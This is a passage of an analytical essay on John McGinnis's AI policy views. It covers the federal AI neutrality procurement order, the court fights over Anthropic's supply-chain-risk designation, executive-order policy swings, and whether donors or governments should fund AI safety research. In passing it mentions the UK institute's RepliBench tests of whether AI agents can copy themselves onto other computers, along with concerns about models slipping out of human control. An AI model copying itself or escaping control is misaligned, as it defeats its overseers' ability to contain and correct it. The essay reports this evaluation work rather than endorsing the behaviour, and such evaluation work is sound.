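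### Buying and commanding

McGinnis praised the third order because it does not directly command AI companies to be neutral. He called such a command "a matter fraught with First Amendment concerns". The order only bars the government from buying from companies that distort their models' answers, and he thought the government had a compelling interest in keeping ideological bias out of its own work. Trump made the same distinction in the order, writing that the government should be slow to regulate how private companies' models work but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology (Federal Register, 2025).

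Other writers share his worry about direct commands. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that treating it as speech is better than letting the government decide what AI may say. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, sees a First Amendment problem in regulating the documents that developers write to set their models' values.

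A condition on purchases is safer, within limits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may attach conditions that define the program it is paying for, but may not use its money to control what recipients say outside that program. The neutrality order fits within this rule as long as it affects only the models that agencies use. But a developer may find it cheaper to train one model for everybody, in which case the condition also shapes what the public gets.

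Neutrality is also hard to define. The Gemini pictures were historically false, so an official could object to them as inaccurate, but many political questions have no answer that both parties would call neutral. McGinnis recognized this difficulty when discussing social media on the podcast, saying, "Who's going to decide what's disinformation is always the problem". An agency that has to certify a model as neutral faces the same problem.

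A harder case arose in 2026 involving Amodei's company, Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Under McGinnis's principle, the Pentagon was free to turn down a product whose terms it disliked. Such a designation goes further because it can also keep a company's products out of other contractors' work for the Pentagon.

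Courts have disagreed about the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in Northern California, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), describes two later rulings. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

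The rulings concern different laws, so both could survive. But McGinnis's distinction between government purchases and government commands cannot explain why the results differed, since in both cases the government was deciding whose products to exclude from its supply chain. The outcome depended on whether the government was punishing a critic or protecting itself. The Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government business in retaliation for their speech. A purchasing decision can therefore be unconstitutional because of its motive, a possibility McGinnis did not consider in his short defense of the neutrality order.

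The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to other AI developers, because every developer that trains and updates its own models can influence them. If that ability is enough to make a company a security risk, officials have wide discretion over which companies to exclude. McGinnis's own account of investment implies that this discretion should worry investors as much as the regulation he opposes. He appears to have written nothing about the dispute.

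### Policy by executive order

On the podcast the host, Joel Beasley, asked McGinnis how he would improve the American political system. His first answer was that Congress should delegate much less power to the president. A president, he argued, represents the middle of his own party, which is nowhere near the middle of the country, while the median member of Congress is more moderate. Policy would also "less jump around". When each new president can reverse the last one's policies, voters on both sides feel that they have to win at any cost. He gave immigration as his example, where he thought the typical voter wanted neither Biden's policy nor Trump's. (His second reform was a primary open to all candidates, with the top two going on to the general election.)

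About ten minutes later he praised Trump for having "completely changed the Biden policy towards AI" by executive order. This was exactly the kind of policy swing he had just complained about. As the law firm Akin noted in *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* (2025), the permitting order revoked an order that Biden had signed on January 14, 2025. That earlier order had also offered federal sites for AI data centers, but with clean energy requirements. Biden's order lasted six months, much less time than it takes to plan and build a large data center.

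McGinnis could reply that he was judging the orders by their content, and that a president has to use the powers he has until Congress takes them back. He could add that less delegation would have limited Biden too. Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to make developers report on their most powerful models. If Congress had kept such powers, Trump would have had less to undo. This defense works well for removing rules, but less well for the export program and the exemptions from environmental review, which need the executive to act and could be canceled by another president.

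Federal AI policy also changed under a single president, in his second year. The Civitas Institute describes a "sea change" in the AI debate within days in May 2026, after the administration had seemed fiercely accelerationist. The voluntary review of frontier models followed in June. McGinnis blames sudden changes of policy on presidents from opposite parties replacing each other, which doesn't explain this one. If anything, this strengthens the case for leaving the decision to Congress.

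Several writers made that case in 2026. In the Society for the Rule of Law's *Alan Raul in Tech Policy Press on AI Regulation* (2026), board president Alan Raul argued that frontier AI is the epitome of a "major question", the kind the Supreme Court says Congress must decide. He also accused the administration of treating AI rules as an obstacle to its accumulation of power. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (2026), Beier and MacCarthy complained that leaders have gone back and forth between promoting AI, letting the industry regulate itself and demanding strict approval before release.

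A law would be more stable, but McGinnis might not like what it contained. If Congress cannot delegate, it has to write the details itself, and in 2023 he warned that a detailed code for AI would soon be out of date. A statute is even harder to revise than an agency's rules. Congress could avoid this problem by passing very little, which would suit his preference for existing law. But the bill drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, runs to 296 pages, according to the Pelican Institute's *Real Action on Artificial Intelligence*.

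## Who does he think should pay for AI safety research?

In 2010, 2014 and 2017, McGinnis wanted government to fund research into friendly AI. By early 2026 he was saying that wealthy donors should fund it and that government could not. He made this argument while promoting a book about the rich, in which AI is a secondary subject.

### A defense of the rich

McGinnis (2026), in *Why Democracy Needs the Rich*, argues that wealthy people improve American democracy by checking other elites. The most important of these is the "clerisy", Samuel Taylor Coleridge's word, which McGinnis uses for the academics, journalists, entertainers and officials who shape opinion for a living. He thinks equal influence is impossible in a democracy, so influential people should at least disagree with one another, and the clerisy mostly doesn't. The Daily Economy's *Why Democracy Needs the Rich* reports his estimate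 that liberal professors outnumber conservative ones at top universities by about twenty to one. The rich, he argues, make their money in many different ways, hold more varied views and can risk being unpopular. They can also pay for things the state neglects. Religion & Liberty Online's *We Can’t Afford to Ditch the Rich* quotes him as writing that private charity "can fill gaps that government programs, constrained by bureaucracy, cannot reach".

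Critics dispute that the rich are politically varied. The New Republic's *A Ridiculous New Book Says We Don’t Love the Rich Enough* cites a Washington Post survey of the 100 richest Americans, which found that more than 80 percent of their political money in 2024 went to Republicans. A few huge donors can dominate that figure, and Musk alone gave more than $291 million, so most of the hundred may not lean Republican. But McGinnis is defending the influence that money brings, so the amount given to each party matters more than the number of donors.

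The book has a chapter on the rich and AI. *Rich pitch* (2026), the Washington Examiner's otherwise favorable review, calls the chapter "a bit bolted-on". The New Republic's reviewer reports that McGinnis expects AI to create more wealth and so make Americans appreciate the rich, and that he thinks direct regulation will probably do more harm than good. McGinnis discussed safety research more fully in his Modern CTO interview.

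### What he told the podcast

McGinnis called AI "a hinge of human history", unlike any other technology. He also called it a public good, because its benefits go far beyond the companies that make it and their customers. His examples were national security, climate modeling and the drugs that may come from DeepMind's work on protein folding. In 2023 he had called it implausible that AI might slip out of human control, but he later said people were right to worry about that, or that a "malefactor" might get control of it.

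His case for relying on donors has four premises:

- Everyone would benefit from research that keeps AI under control.
- Nobody knows yet what will work, so people should try many different approaches.
- Government lacks the money to hire the people it needs and the willingness to try unconventional ideas.
- The rich have both, and they already fund think tanks and institutes that study the risks.

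McGinnis concluded that even if government eventually regulates AI, "the blueprints are gonna come from these institutes". He thought it "the height of folly" to expect a bureaucratic committee to find the answer. In a 2026 interview with City Journal, he applied his old point about officials' fear of blame to research, arguing that officials avoid risk while philanthropists take long shots, as entrepreneurs do.

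One of his long shots was Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. He said people could perhaps control AI by linking up with it, though he stressed that he was not predicting this. He did not mention his 2014 warning that cyborgs could be malevolent. Neuralink might still be worth trying, but by his earlier reasoning it needs safeguards as much as any other AI project.

### Does a public good call for donors?

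Economists usually define a public good more narrowly than McGinnis does, as something that nobody can stop others from using and that one person can use without leaving less for the next. Most AI products don't fit this definition because companies charge for access, but published safety research fits it well. If someone publishes a reliable way to detect a deceptive model, every developer can copy it, and people who paid nothing are safer too.

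This creates a funding problem. Suppose a research program costs $100 million and is worth one dollar to each of 340 million Americans. It is worth doing, but nobody would pay $100 million for a dollar's benefit. The usual solution is a tax, which is how countries pay for national defense. A billionaire who cares about the other 340 million people could also pay for it. McGinnis makes a version of this point when he says that consumers and taxpayers are hard to organize, whereas one foundation can put a billion dollars into a project.

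That is a good reason to welcome donors, but not a reason for government to stay out. Relying on donors also makes the amount of safety research depend on how much a few rich people care about strangers. McGinnis told City Journal that philanthropy could not replace the welfare state, so he accepts that some needs are too important to leave to generosity. His case for treating AI safety differently therefore depends mostly on his claim that government can't do the work.

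### What governments have done

Britain is the best evidence against that claim. In 2023 its government gave £100 million to a new AI taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. The taskforce has since become the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and studies how to control them. It hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year.

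Some of the institute's work bears directly on loss of control. In *RepliBench* (April 2025), it tested whether AI agents could copy themselves onto other computers, a danger Altman had wanted developers to test for in 2023. The models available then could write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The institute has had a serious containment failure, as LawAI notes, but so have leading companies with far more money.

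McGinnis could fairly reply, from his own premises, that measuring a danger is conventional work and that he meant inventing remedies. But the British government has funded some of that too, so public agencies can evidently back risky research, and donors can join them. ARIA, an agency the government created for that purpose, put £59 million into a program seeking mathematical guarantees that AI systems are safe. In 2025, the AI Security Institute also launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. Its partners included Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy.

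The American record supports McGinnis's position better. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute had only about $10 million in 2024, although it recruited Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* notes that Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in February 2025, and describes officials reconsidering after a new frontier model appeared. A researcher who wants ten years of steady support might well prefer a foundation to an agency whose purpose changes this quickly.

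Still, the small American budget was a choice, since Congress gives the National Institutes of Health, the model for McGinnis's 2010 plan, more than $45 billion a year. Government pay is an obstacle because AI companies pay far more, but most nonprofit institutes can't match the companies either.

### How much donors give

McGinnis is right that donors funded AI safety research before governments did. The charity evaluator GiveWell reported in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) that Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to distribute to researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the former Singularity Institute) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million a year. No government had an AI safety institute at the time.

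The largest donor since then has been Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and now calls itself Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical safety research in a single round of grants. That is roughly half the British institute's yearly budget, so Britain, a medium-sized country, now spends on the same scale as the largest private donor. A full comparison is difficult because AI companies don't report their safety spending separately.

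Donors may soon have much more to give. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* predicts that hundreds of billions of dollars in AI wealth will become available "faster than anyone can currently absorb". Only part of it will go to safety, and if the field runs short of good people and projects before it runs short of money, having more money will give rich donors less of an advantage over government.

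The field's dependence on one foundation also weakens McGinnis's argument from variety. In education, his favorite example, different donors back vouchers, charter schools and ordinary public schools. In AI safety, an institute that disagrees with the main funder has had fewer other funders to turn to, and a second large source of money disappeared in 2022.

### The FTX review

That money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His FTX Future Fund had announced about $160 million in grants, some of them for AI safety, before the exchange collapsed in November 2022. His companies had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic. A New York jury found him guilty on seven charges on November 2, 2023, according to Prospect. That month McGinnis reviewed Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried in *The Dramatic Fall of a Crypto King*, published by Law & Liberty.

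McGinnis blamed the disaster partly on effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good for the most people. He called it "one of the new religions of modernity" and "a fantastic philosophy" that neglects duties to people close by in favor of unknown strangers. Bankman-Fried reminded him of Mrs. Jellyby in Dickens's *Bleak House*, who ignores her own children while she plans to help distant nations. McGinnis thought Bankman-Fried and his circle were "peculiarly unfit to be entrusted with any fiduciary responsibilities" because customers' rights could stand in the way of a big payout for the needy.

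McGinnis's own account of the facts does not fit this explanation very well. Effective altruists funded Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, and some helped manage it. They found him reckless, the management team resigned, and most of the effective altruists withdrew their money before he founded FTX. So people who shared Bankman-Fried's philosophy were among the first to object to how he ran a business. McGinnis also called the misuse of customers' funds "the original sin of the financial world", and bankers who were not influenced by philosophers have committed it too. In *Faking It, Making It, Losing It*, published by Project Syndicate, the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired much of the movement, rejected the idea that "the end justifies the means" explains the collapse.

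The review is hard to reconcile with what McGinnis said in 2026, because effective altruists fund many of the institutes he praised. Open Philanthropy has been the movement's main funder, and GiveWell is one of its best-known organizations. AI safety research mostly protects strangers, many of them not yet born, and McGinnis ridiculed Bankman-Fried for that kind of concern. He did not discuss AI in the review or effective altruism on the podcast, so he has not said how the two views fit together.

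He would probably say that someone unfit to look after other people's money can still be a good donor. That removes much of the tension. But he also expects the institutes to draft the blueprints for regulation, and whoever does that has a duty to the public much like a trustee's. If effective altruists' philosophy made them unfit to hold customers' deposits, he needs to explain why readers should trust them to draft these blueprints.

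Crary (2026), a critic on the left, objects to the same donors on different grounds. In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, she describes philanthropy around the big AI companies as "reputation-laundering on an unprecedented scale". She says its main ideological instrument is longtermism, a tradition related to effective altruism that gives great weight to the distant future. McGinnis might dismiss her as a member of the clerisy, but it is fair to ask whether donors who made a fortune from AI want a better reputation.

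### The interests of those who build AI

When Beasley mentioned that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had credited Trump's energy policies with saving the American AI industry, McGinnis replied that Huang had an economic interest and might say "even extravagant things" to keep the president's favor. He did not apply the same caution to donors to AI safety research, though many of them own part of the industry. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded safety research for years, were both early investors in Anthropic. In October 2025 OpenAI's foundation, which then owned about a quarter of the company, promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI.

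These interests may lead a company to play down risks to avoid delays, or to exaggerate them to get rules that its rivals can't afford to follow. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, accuses Amodei of exaggerating risks for this purpose, much as McGinnis suspected OpenAI of doing in 2023. McGinnis would probably argue that rival interests check each other in AI as they do in politics. That can work for opinions, but it works less well when only the companies have the evidence.

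METR, a nonprofit that relies on donations, says it has not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to their models. This is the independence McGinnis hopes for. But METR can examine only what the companies agree to show it. Donors can pay for more evaluators, but only a government can force a company to give them access, and the British institute has also had to rely on voluntary access.

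On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. According to Axios, some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. These employees usually own shares in their companies, so their worry deserves some weight, although outsiders can't test the models. In the same article, OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Such assurances are easy to change, and according to an opinion article syndicated by ArcaMax, Anthropic had dropped the binding principles in its main safety policy earlier that year.

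McGinnis has trusted a company's assurances before, when he cited Google's advisory board on AI dangers in 2014. Google never published the board's membership. Walter Isaacson writes in *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk hosted a meeting of the safety council at SpaceX and came away thinking it was worthless. In 2021 Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal that DeepMind's founders had tried for years to win more independence and failed, and that a board mostly of senior Google executives would oversee its work. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) adds that Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist". Google DeepMind does publish serious safety research, so McGinnis was right that the company had some incentive to do it. But the advisory board he had cited as evidence never gave outsiders a check on the company.

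AI fortunes also increasingly depend on government decisions about exports, permits and model releases. In an otherwise warm review of *Why Democracy Needs the Rich*, the political scientist Michael Munger warns that McGinnis underplays how much wealth can come from political access instead of success in the market. Donors whose wealth depends on officials' goodwill are less independent than the book's argument requires.

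McGinnis told City Journal that a healthy democracy needs "a lot of disclosure" about people's dealings with government and strong conflict-of-interest rules, for the rich as well as for unions. Applied to AI, those rules would plausibly require an institute that drafts regulation to disclose its donors and their stakes in AI companies.
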